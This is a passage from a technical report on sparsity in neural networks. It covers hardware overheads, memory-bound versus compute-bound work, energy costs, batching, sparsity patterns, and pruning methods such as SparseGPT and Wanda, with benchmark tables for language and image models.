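In practice e also changes with s, because some overhead is fixed. Suppose that starting the sparse routine and handling its index always takes 5% of the dense time, and that the rest runs at full speed. At 90% sparsity the operation then takes 0.10 + 0.05 of the dense time, so e is 0.67 and the gain is 6.7 times. At 99% it takes 0.01 + 0.05, and e drops to 0.17. The remaining work has fallen tenfold, but the gain has risen only to 17 times, and it can never pass 20. Hoefler and colleagues describe the same levelling-off, though in 2021 they thought it applied only to sparsities that deep-learning models had yet to reach. The overhead can be larger on real hardware.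 In *Where Activation Sparsity and KV-Cache Sparsity Cross in LLM Decoding*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured a fixed overhead of about 2 milliseconds on an A100, where a dense step took under 11, which would limit the gain to about 5 times.

### Waiting for memory or for arithmetic

A chip can read from memory and calculate at the same time, so the slower of the two activities sets the running time. Engineers describe this with the roofline model. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, use it in this form:

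attainable speed = the smaller of P and M × I

P is the chip's peak number of operations per second, M is its memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and I is the arithmetic intensity, or operations the program does per byte it reads. The program is memory-bound when I is below P/M and compute-bound when I is above it. An A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations and read about 2 trillion bytes per second, so its threshold is about 153 operations per byte.

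A language model generating text for a single user falls far below that threshold. It produces one token at a time and reads all its weights for each. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and is used in two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the intensity is 1 operation per byte. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion weights, which occupy 16 gigabytes. For each token, an A100 needs at least 7.8 milliseconds to read them but only 0.05 milliseconds for the arithmetic.

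For memory-bound work, the storage format matters more than the number of multiplications. If the chip skipped 90% of the multiplications but still read every weight, it would save less than 0.05 milliseconds. If it stored the 90% sparse weights with a bitmap, it would read 2.6 gigabytes instead of 16 and finish in 1.3 milliseconds, about 6 times as fast. It could even put the zeros back after reading and multiply by all of them, because the arithmetic takes so little time.

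A language model processes the whole prompt in one pass before it writes its answer. All the prompt's tokens share each loading of the weights, so for a long prompt, the arithmetic per byte loaded is well above the level at which computation, rather than memory bandwidth, limits speed. Storing the weights in less space doesn't make this compute-bound phase faster, so the chip has to skip the multiplications by zero.

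Sparsity can also turn compute-bound work into memory-bound work, because it usually removes more operations than bytes. Suppose a dense layer of 8-bit weights needs 1.5 milliseconds for arithmetic and 1 millisecond for reading. At 90% sparsity, the arithmetic could drop to 0.15 milliseconds, but reading drops only to 0.225 milliseconds if a bitmap marks the nonzero weights. Reading now takes longer than arithmetic, so the layer runs 6.7 times faster instead of 10.

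For every new token, a language model reads its weights and also its key-value cache, a record of earlier tokens. Patel and Singh calculate that the cache of Llama 3 8B grows to 17.2 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens, more than the weights. Pruning the weights doesn't shrink the cache, so in the example above the total to read would fall from 33.2 gigabytes to 19.8, and the best possible gain would drop from about 6 times to 1.7.

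### The energy of moving data

A chip can read data and calculate at the same time, but it still spends energy on both. *How to keep pushing ML accelerator performance?* (Verhelst, Benini and Verma, 2025) models the energy of a task as the number of operations times the energy per operation, plus the number of bytes read times the energy per byte, with a separate term for each level of memory. Its illustrative figures are 0.5 picojoules for an operation, 0.1 for a byte from the nearest memory and 100 for a byte from outside the chip. At those values, a program has to do 200 operations with each byte from outside the chip before arithmetic takes as much energy as reading.

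Mark Horowitz published the most widely quoted energy measurements in 2014, for 45-nanometre chips. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) gives them as 0.4 to 3.7 picojoules for an arithmetic operation, 10 to 100 for a read from on-chip cache, and 1,300 to 2,600 for a 64-bit read from off-chip memory.

AI chips now use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks right beside the processor and needs less energy. *RPU* (2026) cites a reported 3.44 picojoules per bit for the HBM3e generation. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026) uses a model based on real chips and estimates 6.24 to 6.73 picojoules per bit for the newer HBM4, and almost the same for HBM3e at top speed. The two HBM3e estimates differ by about a factor of two. At these rates, reading a 16-bit weight takes 55 to 108 picojoules, compared with Dally's figure of 1.5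 picojoules for a multiplication and an addition.

For a single user, a chip that reads a zero weight and then skips the multiplication saves less than 3% of the energy. Nearly all the possible saving comes from not reading the weight. When 64 tokens share one read, it takes only 0.9 to 1.7 picojoules per token, about as much as the arithmetic, so skipping multiplications becomes worthwhile. A simple way to skip them is to idle a multiplier whenever one of its inputs is zero. This saves energy but no time, because the other multipliers are still working during that step.

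The thresholds for time and energy can also differ. Verhelst and colleagues point out that arithmetic can limit a chip's speed while memory uses most of its energy. Moving fewer bytes would then save energy without making the program faster.

Better transistors have reduced the energy used by arithmetic more than the energy used by data movement. According to *Exstill* (2026), Google's engineers found that the energy efficiency of arithmetic improved by 2.1 to 4.3 times between 45 and 7 nanometres. Small on-chip memories improved by only 1.3 to 2.4 times, and wires by less than 2. If this continues, the energy saved by not moving a byte will keep growing relative to the energy saved by skipping a multiplication.

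### What happens in a batch

Companies that run language models usually process many users' tokens as a batch, so that the chip reads the weights once for all of them. With static sparsity, the same weights are zero for every token, so batching doesn't change how many weights the chip must read. With dynamic sparsity, different tokens use different weights, so the chip must read every weight that at least one token in the batch uses.

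Suppose that each token needs a random share p of the weights. The chance that a given token does not need a particular weight is 1−p, and the chance that none of B tokens needs it is (1−p)^B. The share the chip has to read is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^B

If p is 5%, a single token needs 5% of the weights, but a batch of 64 tokens needs 96%. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) uses this formula for mixtures of experts, where p is the share of experts the router picks for each token.

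The operations remain sparse, since each token still uses only its own 5%. But this saves time only when arithmetic is the bottleneck. The table below compares the sparse model with a dense one at the same batch size. It combines the batch formula with the roofline for an A100 and 16-bit weights, on the optimistic assumptions that all the weights are dynamically sparse and that e is 1.

| Tokens in batch | Weights read | Operations avoided | Ideal speed-up |
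|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% | 20 |
| 16 | 56% | 95% | 1.8 |
| 64 | 96% | 95% | 1.04 |
| 153 | 100% | 95% | 1 |
| 612 | 100% | 95% | 4 |
| 3,060 | 100% | 95% | 20 |

The gain disappears in the middle of the table and returns at the bottom. The dense model reaches the point where arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights at 153 tokens. The sparse model reaches it at 3,060, because each weight applies to only a twentieth of the tokens. Between 153 and 3,060 tokens, each extra token slows down only the dense model. As with experts, the chip still has to store every weight.

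The formula assumes that weights are selected independently for each token and that all weights are equally likely to be used. Lee and colleagues tested a similar case with a method that skips about half of a model's weights for each token. Processing one text used 52% of the weights, while batches of two, four and eight texts used 75%, 92% and 98.5%. With p at 52%, the formula gives slightly higher values for these batches: 77%, 95% and 99.7%.

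Unequal use of the weights makes a bigger difference at low p. If half of the weights each have a 9% chance of use and the other half 1%, the average is still 5%, but a batch of 64 uses 74% of them instead of 96%. *Deja Vu* (2023), an early study of dynamic sparsity in language models, inferred unequal use because the number of active neurons did not grow in proportion to the batch. That is weak evidence on its own, since 1−(1−p)^B doesn't grow in proportion to B even when use is equal. *Polar Sparsity* (Shrestha, Settlemyer and colleagues, 2025) found differences between layers. In the early layers of the model OPT-66B, a token activates under 1% of the neurons on average, and much of the sparsity remains even in large batches.

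Models also tend to pick the same experts for tokens from the same text. Lan (2026), in *Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, recorded which experts three models picked for consecutive tokens of Wikipedia articles. A token shared 36 to 49% of its experts with the previous token, compared with 6 to 13% under random choice. One of the models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, picks 8 of 128 experts for each token. The formula predicts that eight tokens need 40% of the experts, but Lan's measurements imply about 21%. Tokens from unrelated users probably share fewer experts.

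Some experts break the assumption in the other direction. Erdil notes that models such as DeepSeek-V3 have shared experts, which process every token, so the chip reads them even for a batch of one. Measured batches also don't always follow the curve. *XShare* (2026) reports that batches of 32 used 62% of all experts and batches of 64 used 95%. No single value of p fits both results, because a p that gives 95% at 64 tokens would give 78% at 32.

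Batching does not reduce sparsity in the key-value cache, because each text has its own cache and one user's tokens never force the chip to read entries from another's. Shrestha and colleagues found that sparsity in attention stayed the same at every batch size, while sparsity in the neurons fell as batches grew.

### Why sparse work runs more slowly

Dense computation is fast largely because the numbers it needs are known in advance and each can be used many times. *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025) describes how Google's chips do this with a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers. Numbers pass from one multiplier to the next, so the chip reuses each number more than 100 times after fetching it, and the energy overhead of a calculation falls more than tenfold. If 90% of the weights are zeros at random positions, an activation passing through 256 multipliers meets a nonzero weight in only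 about 26 of them. The designer can leave the other multipliers idle, which wastes computing time, or add circuits that match nonzero weights with the activations they multiply, which take up chip area and use energy.

Scattered positions also waste memory bandwidth. A sparse format packs the remaining weights side by side, but the activations they multiply may be far apart in memory. Graphics processors fetch data in blocks of at least 32 bytes, or sixteen 16-bit numbers. If a row needs only one of the sixteen, the chip moves sixteen times as much data as it uses. Shrestha and colleagues cite irregular memory access as one reason companies make little use of pruned language models.

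Even large, contiguous pieces can be slower to read when the choice of pieces varies. Lan compared a routine that reads each expert once per batch with one that reads it again for every token that needs it. For two tokens, the first routine requested 72 to 83% as many bytes as the second, but it handled them at 37 to 75% of the speed and was slower in every case. The earlier break-even condition also applies to bytes, so reading fewer of them saves time only if e is greater than the share of the bytes that remains.

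Uneven load also lowers e. In the twelve-weight example, the rows have two, one and one remaining weights. If three multipliers take a row each, the dense computation needs four steps. The sparse one needs two, because the multipliers with one weight must wait for the one with two. At 67% sparsity the gain could be 3, but it is only 2, so e is two thirds.

Randomly placed zeros cause the most imbalance when each multiplier has only a small piece of the matrix. If 32 multipliers take 16 weights each at 90% sparsity, they have 1.6 nonzero weights on average, but the busiest one typically has four or five. The expected gain is then about 3.6 times instead of 10. If each multiplier takes 1,600 weights, the differences mostly average out and the gain rises to about 8.7 times. But larger pieces need more memory next to each multiplier, and some rows in real pruned networks can have many more nonzero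 weights than others.

### Three patterns of zeros

Engineers can avoid much of this loss by restricting where the zeros may fall. Unstructured sparsity allows zeros anywhere. In block sparsity, pruning removes or keeps whole blocks of neighbouring weights, such as four-by-four squares. In N:M sparsity, each group of M consecutive weights has at most N non-zeros, so a 2:4 pattern has at most two in every four.

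The restrictions leave far fewer arrangements to choose from. The table counts them for 16 weights in a row, of which pruning keeps 8.

| Pattern | Possible arrangements | Bits of index |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured, with a bitmap | 12,870 | 16 |
| 2:4 | 1,296 | 16 |
| Blocks of four | 6 | 4 |

Restricting where zeros can go makes it harder to keep accuracy. Suppose that pruning removes the smallest weights and that four neighbouring weights are 5, 4, 3 and 0.1. Unstructured pruning could remove only the 0.1, but a 2:4 pattern requires two zeros in every four weights, so it would also remove the 3. Block sparsity is stricter still because it keeps or removes whole blocks. In a block of 16, pruning could remove one important weight along with 15 useless ones, or keep all 16 to preserve the important one.

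Pruning weights in blocks shrinks the index. For the 10,000 by 10,000 matrix at 90% sparsity, a bitmap with one bit for each four-by-four block takes 6 Mbit instead of 100, which raises the memory saving from 4.4 times to 9.3 times. The chip can also process each block as a small dense matrix. Hoefler and colleagues note that pruning whole neurons leaves a smaller dense network. This network needs no index and runs on ordinary hardware at an e close to 1.

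A 2:4 pattern needs as large an index as a bitmap. Two bits locate each of the two weights kept in every group of four, so a matrix of 8-bit weights shrinks 1.6 times rather than 2. But because the pattern is regular, the activation each multiplier needs is always one of four neighbours, and every group contains the same amount of work, so no multiplier has to wait for another. However, a chip built for 2:4 can speed up a multiplication at most twofold, even if 90% of the network's weights could be removed.

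A pattern that gives only a twofold speedup can still compete with unstructured sparsity if the chip runs it at full speed. An unstructured layer speeds up by e/(1−s), where s is the fraction of weights that are zero and e is the fraction of full speed the chip reaches on the rest. To exceed twofold, it needs an e above 0.2 at 90% sparsity, or above 0.4 at 80%. The better pattern depends on how fast the chip handles irregular zeros and on how many weights each pattern can remove before accuracy suffers.

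## Removing weights from a network

How many weights researchers can remove from a network depends mainly on how they choose the weights and how much they train the network afterwards. The simplest method, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero.

### Pruning the smallest weights

Magnitude pruning has four steps:

1. Train the dense network.
2. Rank the weights by absolute value, so that −3 counts as larger than 2, and set the smallest to zero.
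3. Train the network further while holding the pruned weights at zero, so that the others can make up for the loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network reaches the target sparsity.

Each round removes only some of the weights, because removing many at once does damage that further training cannot repair. If every round removes a fifth of the remaining weights, the fraction left after n rounds is 0.8ⁿ, and it takes ten or eleven rounds to reach 90% sparsity.

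A weight that looks useless in one round of pruning can become useful after its neighbours are removed. Hoefler and colleagues describe a 2016 method that keeps pruned weights in memory and can restore them. It cut the training steps needed to prune AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, from 4.8 million to 0.7 million and raised the sparsity from 89% to 94%.

Magnitude pruning is hard to beat on image networks. In 2019, Gale and two colleagues compared it with methods that learn which weights to drop. Those methods could take three times as long and use twice the memory, but they did better only above about 95% sparsity, and even there a well-tuned version of magnitude pruning came close.

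### The image results behind the claim

The best-known early results come from Song Han and colleagues, who in 2016 cut the storage needed for AlexNet and a larger network, VGG-16, by factors of 35 and 49 without loss of accuracy. Pruning removed about 90% of the weights, a factor of roughly 10. The rest of the reduction came from quantisation, which made groups of weights share one value, and from Huffman coding, which gives common values shorter codes.

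Pruning reduced the arithmetic by less than it reduced the number of weights. Han and colleagues pruned 91 to 96% of the weights in fully connected layers, where every output uses every input, but only 15 to 65% in convolutional layers, which slide a small set of weights across the image. The convolutional layers hold few of the weights in these networks but account for most of the arithmetic, and their ideal gain at this sparsity is only 1.2 to 2.9 times.

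ResNet-50 has far fewer weights to spare than VGG-16. The survey reports these results for pruned versions, compared with about 76% for the dense network:

| Method | Accuracy at 80% sparsity | Accuracy at 90% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | 76.5% | 75.2% |
| Second-order pruning | 76.8% | – |
| RigL (sparse throughout training) | 76.6% | 75.7% |

At 80% sparsity the network loses no accuracy, and at 90% it loses up to one percentage point. This fits the survey's estimate that ResNet-50 can gain at most 5 times in efficiency. But weight sparsity can overstate the reduction in computation. In experiments with a VGG network at 95% sparsity and ResNet-50 at 90%, computation fell by only 2.7 to 5.6 times, compared with ideal reductions of 20 and 10 times.

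### Pruning by effect on the output

A small weight can matter a great deal if it multiplies a large input. Second-order pruning therefore estimates how much the loss would rise if a weight w became zero:

change in loss ≈ −g × w + ½ × h × w²

Here g is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and h is the curvature, or how quickly the slope changes. Training ends where the loss is nearly flat, so g is close to zero and the second term mostly determines how much removing the weight changes the loss. Optimal Brain Damage (1989) ranks weights by this term. Optimal Brain Surgeon (1993) also accounts for how weights interact and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each removal.

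Suppose one row of a layer has the weights 1 and 2, and two sample inputs are (3, 1) and (1, 0). The outputs are 3×1 + 1×2 = 5 and 1×1 + 0×2 = 1. The table shows the squared error in those outputs from removing each weight on its own.

| Weight removed | Error if the other weight stays the same | Error after adjusting the other weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.4 |

Magnitude pruning would remove the weight of 1, giving an error of 10. Optimal Brain Surgeon would instead remove the larger weight, 2, and raise the other from 1 to 1.6. The outputs would then be 4.8 and 1.6, with an error of 0.4.

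The method gets both answers from a matrix H, whose entries are the products of each pair of inputs, summed over the samples. In the example, H has the rows (10, 3) and (3, 1), and its inverse H⁻¹ has the rows (1, −3) and (−3, 10). The error from removing the mth weight is the square of that weight divided by the mth diagonal entry of H⁻¹. This gives 1²/1 = 1 for the first weight and 2²/10 = 0.4 for the second.

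Choosing carefully which weights to remove matters most when the network isn't retrained afterward. In one experiment in the survey, the digit-reading network LeNet had an error rate below 5% after pruning with second-order information and above 80% after pruning by magnitude, both measured before any retraining. Retraining closed much of that gap, but the second-order version needed less than a two-hundredth as many steps to recover.

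### Pruning a language model in one pass

Repeated rounds of training are too expensive for most people who want to prune a large language model, so they often prune in one shot, with no training afterwards. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, made this work for models with more than 100 billion weights. Their method runs 128 passages of web text through the model, each 2,048 tokens long, and handles one layer at a time. It looks for a pruned matrix that gives nearly the same outputs as the original on those passages, by minimising the error

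‖WX − (M ⊙ Ŵ)X‖²

W is the original weight matrix, Ŵ holds the adjusted weights, and X holds the layer's inputs. M is a mask with a 1 for each weight to keep and a 0 for each weight to remove. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries, and the double bars with the exponent mean the sum of the squared differences.

No known method finds the best M and Ŵ together in a reasonable time for a large matrix. Even with the mask fixed, adjusting the remaining weights exactly is slow because each row keeps different weights and needs its own matrix inverse. For a layer with d rows and d columns, the time grows as d⁴. SparseGPT goes through the columns from left to right, and when it removes a weight, it adjusts only the weights to its right in the same row. All the rows can then share one sequence of inverses, and the time grows as d³. Adjusting fewer weights makes up for each removal slightly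 less well, but SparseGPT can prune a model with 175 billion weights in about four hours on one A100.

Frantar and Alistarh tested the method on OPT, a family of language models Meta released in 2022. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

| OPT model | Dense | 50% by magnitude | 50% by SparseGPT | 2:4 by SparseGPT |
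|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion weights | 12.47 | 265 | 13.48 | 17.18 |
| 13 billion | 10.13 | 12,000 | 11.17 | 12.96 |
| 66 billion | 9.34 | 4,200 | 9.32 | 10.09 |
| 175 billion | 8.35 | 43,000 | 8.21 | 8.74 |

Magnitude pruning works well on ResNet-50 at 80% sparsity with retraining, but without retraining it ruins these models at 50%. On the largest model, it does significant damage beyond 10% sparsity, whereas SparseGPT reaches 60% with similar damage. The 2:4 pattern does more damage than unstructured pruning at every model size, as expected given that it restricts where the zeros can go.

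### Newer models and harder tests

The 50% result has not carried over well to newer models. Wanda, a simpler one-shot method, ranks each weight by its size times the typical size of its input, removes the lowest-ranked weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *CAST* that pruning LLaMA-2-7B to a 2:4 pattern with Wanda lowered its score on MMLU, a broad four-choice test of knowledge, from 45.3% to 27.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

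Retraining recovers most of these losses. *SparseForge* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compiles results for LLaMA-2-7B at 2:4 sparsity, with accuracy averaged over seven sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Version | Tokens of retraining | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | none | 56.4% | 5.12 |
| Wanda | none | 46.0% | 11.29 |
| SparseGPT | none | 47.2% | 10.42 |
| Plain retraining | 10 billion | 54.7% | 5.78 |
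| CAST | 7.5 billion | 55.9% | 5.58 |
| SparseForge | 5 billion | 57.3% | 6.09 |
| CAST | 40 billion | 57.5% | 5.21 |

CAST and SparseForge both delay the final choice of which weights to remove. CAST shrinks the two smallest weights in each group of four a little at a time and checks every ten steps whether they are still the smallest, so a weight that proves useful can recover. SparseForge multiplies each weight by a number between 0 and 1 and gradually pushes that number to 0 or 1, using the curvature of the loss to decide which.

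The last two sparse versions score higher than the dense model, but they had billions of tokens of extra training that the dense model did not, so the scores don't show that pruning improved it. In a separate test of SparseForge, switching the training text from ordinary web text to a better mixture raised accuracy by 2 points. SparseForge also adds a small set of dense weights to each layer, without which accuracy falls by 2.2 points. Both sparse models still predict text less well than the dense one, especially SparseForge, which has a perplexity of 6.09 against the dense model's 5.12.

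Pruning lowers scores more on reasoning tests than on multiple-choice questions. *SlideSparse* (Shao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) pruned Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, by magnitude. The model's average on reasoning tests fell from 54.0% to 51.6% with a 6:8 pattern, which is 25% sparsity, and to 15.3% with 2:4. In the SparseForge experiments, the same model lost only 3.2 points at 2:4, partly because the pruning method was better and partly because the questions were easier.

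*SpenseGPT* (2026) reports results for two larger models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science, programming and following instructions. Weights were removed only from the feed-forward layers, which sit between the attention steps and hold most of a model's weights, and the models were not retrained afterwards. The 25% and 37.5% rows use the strongest of the paper's own methods.

| Sparsity of feed-forward layers | Qwen3-32B | Seed-OSS-36B |
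|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.7% | 73.9% |
| 25% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
| 37.5% | 67.8% | 70.4% |
| 50%, SparseGPT | 60.3% | 65.2% |
| 50%, Wanda | 19.0% | 9.9% |

On these tests, a model can lose about a quarter of its feed-forward weights with almost no drop in performance. Similarly, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026), a language model acting as judge rated the written reasoning of a 20% sparse model slightly above that of the dense original. But the ideal efficiency gain at 25% sparsity is only 1.33 times.

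Higher sparsity figures in recent papers often apply to only one component of the model. *QK-Wanda* (2026) prunes only the query and key matrices, which the attention step uses to compare tokens. It reports that Llama-2-70B keeps an average accuracy of 71.8% when these matrices are 80% sparse, compared with 65.9% for ordinary Wanda. The matrices hold about 9% of the model's weights, so the model as a whole is about 7% sparse.

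### Did older networks have more spare weights?

A common explanation for the falling figures is that older networks had more weights than they needed. The more text a language model learns from, the more each weight has to store, and the fewer weights there should be to remove. Recent models have trained on much more text per weight. OPT-2.7B learned from about 67 tokens per weight, while Qwen3-1.7B learned from about 21,000.

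The SparseForge results offer at most weak support for this. At 2:4 sparsity, GPT-2 XL and OPT-2.7B lost 1.2 and 1.1 points of accuracy, while three Qwen3 models lost 2.4 to 3.2. But the older models had less accuracy above chance to lose. Guessing would score about 36% on these questions, and OPT-2.7B scores only 48% when dense. The two older models lost 9 to 12% of their margin over guessing and the Qwen3 models lost 8 to 15%, so most of the difference disappears.

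One-shot pruning is a cleaner test because no retraining hides the damage. *Dynamic Low-Rank Sparse Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2025) applies SparseGPT at the same sparsity to several generations of Meta's models:

| Model | Training tokens per weight | Dense accuracy | Pruned accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 70B | about 30 | 69.1% | 68.9% | 0.2 |
| LLaMA-1 7B | about 150 | 61.7% | 58.0% | 3.8 |
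| LLaMA-2 7B | about 300 | 61.9% | 59.3% | 2.6 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | about 1,900 | 65.6% | 61.0% | 4.6 |

The model with the least training per weight lost almost nothing, and the model with the most lost the most. Of the two in between, the one with more training per weight lost less, so training per weight can't be the whole explanation. Model size may also matter independently. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) removes whole units, such as neurons, from Qwen3 models. At 20% pruning, the 32-billion-weight model lost 1.0 point and the 4-billion-weight model lost 2.4.

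The explanation fits the image networks well and the language models moderately well. It also weakens the case for expecting a large gain from pruning, because if a network has weights to spare, its developers could have trained a smaller dense network instead.

### The smaller dense model as a baseline

A pruned model can perform almost as well as its dense original and still be a poor use of computing power. In *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023) argue that a fair test compares a 50% sparse model with a dense model half the size, trained with the same total computation, including the computation used for pruning. Older image experiments could ignore this because ResNet-50 soon stops improving with more training and performs poorly when scaled down. But language models keep improving with more training, and scaling them down works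 well.

The OPT results allow a comparison at roughly equal numbers of remaining weights. All the figures are perplexities.

| Weights remaining | Pruned to 50% | Pruned to 2:4 | Dense model of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 billion (from 2.7) | 13.48 | 17.18 | 14.62 (1.3 billion) |
| 6.5 billion (from 13) | 11.17 | 12.96 | 10.86 (6.7 billion) |
| 15 billion (from 30) | 9.79 | 10.90 | 10.13 (13 billion) |
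| 33 billion (from 66) | 9.32 | 10.09 | 9.56 (30 billion) |

Unstructured pruning slightly outperforms the smaller dense model in three of four cases. The 2:4 pattern, the only one of the two that Nvidia's chips accelerate directly, does worse than the dense model in every case. The comparison also favours the pruned models, because the larger originals took about twice as much compute to train and a sparse model needs extra memory for its index.

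Retraining improves the result more for older models than for newer ones. After SparseForge, GPT-2 XL has about as many weights as the dense GPT-2 Large and scores 44.3%, compared with 42.8% for GPT-2 Large. Qwen3-14B keeps about 7 billion weights and scores 65.4%, slightly below the dense Qwen3-8B's 65.7%. Removing whole units works less well. Qwen3-32B scores 66.5% after losing half its size this way, only about a point more than the dense Qwen3-4B, which is a quarter the size of the pruned model.

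Pruning is still useful to someone who has a large model and no suitable smaller one. For a developer planning a whole family of models, training a smaller dense model is a strong alternative.

### Training with few weights from the start

Pruning after training doesn't reduce the computation used in training, because the dense network must be fully trained first and any retraining adds more. Sparsity can reduce training computation only if the network is sparse during training.

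Choosing the zeros at random and leaving them in place works badly, because nobody knows in advance which connections the network will need. Drop-and-regrow methods, also called dynamic sparse training, change which connections are active during training. Suppose a layer has 1,000 possible weights and 100 active ones. Every few hundred training steps, the method might remove the 30 smallest active weights and activate 30 others, starting them at zero. The layer stays at 90% sparsity, but over time the method tries many more than 100 connections.

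The methods differ in how they choose the new connections. SET (2018) adds them at random. RigL (2020) adds the absent weights with the largest gradients, which are those that would reduce the loss fastest if changed. RigL therefore needs a gradient for every possible weight, but only at the steps where it moves connections.

RigL reached 76.6% accuracy with ResNet-50 at 80% sparsity by training for five times as many steps as usual. Each step took a fifth of the computation of a dense step, so the network was smaller but training it took about as much computation as a dense run. At 90% sparsity, the same schedule needs about half the operations of a dense run and loses up to one percentage point of accuracy.

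*Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) notes that few researchers have tried this on large language models. One difficulty is that training software adjusts the size of each weight's updates according to that weight's past gradients. A newly activated weight has none, so its updates are often far too large. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) describes a recent method that phases in these updates, which its developers tested on models with 60 million to 1 billion weights.

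### How much dense size a sparse model is worth

A third approach starts dense and prunes during training. Frantar and colleagues trained 48 language models and 112 image models this way in 2023, removing weights between 25% and 75% of the way through. They found that the loss L follows the formula

L = (a × (1−S)^b + c) × (1/N)^p + (k/D)^q + e

S is the sparsity, N is the number of weights that remain, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the model grows, the second shrinks with more data, and e is the loss that no model can avoid. Because sparsity appears only in the first bracket, it makes the remaining weights more effective by the same factor regardless of model size or training length.

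That factor converts to an equivalent dense size. A model with N remaining weights at 75% sparsity does as well as a dense model with 2.16N weights trained on the same data. Frantar, Evci and colleagues (2025) repeated the measurement in *Compression Scaling Laws* with newer language models and better-tuned training, and found somewhat higher values. All values in the table are relative to a dense model with N weights.

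| Sparsity | Size before pruning | Equivalent dense size (2023) | Equivalent dense size (2025) | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.59 | 1.74 | 1.4 |
| 75% | 4 | 2.16 | 2.49 | 2.1 |
| 87.5% | 8 | 2.63 | – | 3.6 |

The third and fourth columns give the gain from sparsity at constant quality. Removing seven weights in eight produces a model that matches a dense one only 2.63 times its size, so the gain is well below eightfold. Raising sparsity from 50% to 75% increases the 2023 value by 36%, but going on to 87.5% increases it by only another 22%. The formula levels off as sparsity approaches 100%, and results sometimes got worse at 64-fold compression. A hundredfold gain at equal quality is far beyond what these experiments suggest.

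Sparsity patterns that suit chips fall further behind unstructured pruning as sparsity rises. In the 2023 experiments, the 2:4 pattern had an equivalent size of 1.56, close to that of unstructured pruning at 50% sparsity. The 1:4 pattern, which removes 75% of the weights, reached only 1.62, compared with 2.16 for unstructured pruning at the same sparsity.

The last column follows from the 2023 pruning schedule and assumes that the chip skips each weight as soon as it is removed. At 75% sparsity, training then takes about as many operations as training the equivalent dense model, but the finished model is less than half the size. On a chip that cannot skip zeros, training takes 4 times as many operations as training the small dense model, instead of 2.1 times.

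Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *The Journey Matters*, found a simpler rule that explains this break-even. The final loss depends on the average number of weights during training, whether or not that number changes. In their runs to 80% sparsity, the model averaged 40% of its starting size and ended at 20%. It matched a dense model that was 40% of the starting size and used the same training computation, so the finished model was half as large for the same quality. Jin and colleagues call this lossless compression by a factor of 2, which is fair only if the comparison is with that dense model and not the original. They could not demonstrate any saving in practice because their software still multiplied by the zeros.

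Long training makes sparsity more attractive. The Chinchilla optimum is the ideal balance between model size and training data for a given amount of computation. Developers usually train beyond it to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. In the 2023 language experiments, 50% sparsity became the best choice at just under 3 times the Chinchilla amount of training if the chip skips zeros during training, and at about 70 times if it does not. LLaMA-2-7B received about 14 times the Chinchilla amount.

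The same experiments show that pruning is more efficient than sparse training from scratch if a trained model already exists. Pruning a fully trained image model worked well using 5.6% of its training budget. Reaching the same quality from scratch at 50% or 75% sparsity took 4 to 5 times as much data as the pruning alone, but only about a quarter as much training as the original training and pruning combined.

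The largest reported gain comes from training with little data. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) finds that when models train on the same text many times, sparse ones match the accuracy of dense ones with 8 to 10 times fewer training operations. Dense models overfit repeated text, and sparsity may limit this overfitting. The experiments used as few as 1.3 billion tokens and about 10²⁰ operations, far fewer than a leading model's training uses, so it is unclear how far the result extends.

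### Losses that an average hides

A small drop in average accuracy can hide a large drop on particular inputs. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues showed that pruned image networks with almost unchanged overall accuracy did much worse on a small share of images and categories, often unusual ones.

Studies of language models find similar unevenness between tasks. When SparseForge pruned Qwen3-1.7B to a 2:4 pattern, average accuracy across seven tests fell by 3.2 points. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 70.8% to 56.7%, where guessing would give 50%, while on another test it rose slightly. Even when *POP* (2026) pruned 20% of Qwen3-8B by removing whole units, the model lost between 0.9 and 9.6 points, depending on the task, on five tasks that require written answers.

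The SpenseGPT experiments show where large models suffer. The table gives the points lost when SparseGPT removed half of the feed-forward weights.

| Test | Qwen3-32B | Seed-OSS-36B |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 11.8 | 8.9 |
| Following instructions | 10.0 | 1.1 |
| Programming | 17.1 | 17.0 |

Performance fell most on programming in both models. This may be because SparseGPT preserves a layer's outputs on a sample of text, and so may not protect abilities rarely needed for that text as well. Small errors may also accumulate more in long answers, although competition mathematics also needs long answers and its performance fell much less.

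Perplexity is an especially poor guide to such losses. After SparseForge pruned and retrained Qwen3-1.7B, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text improved from 15.6 to 10.5, but its average accuracy fell. Retraining on web text probably made the model better at predicting ordinary prose even as it became worse at answering questions.

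## Chips that skip zeros

A pruned network runs faster only if the chip takes less time to find the remaining weights than it would take to multiply by the zeros. This is hard because chips do those multiplications very quickly.

### Why dense matrix units are hard to beat

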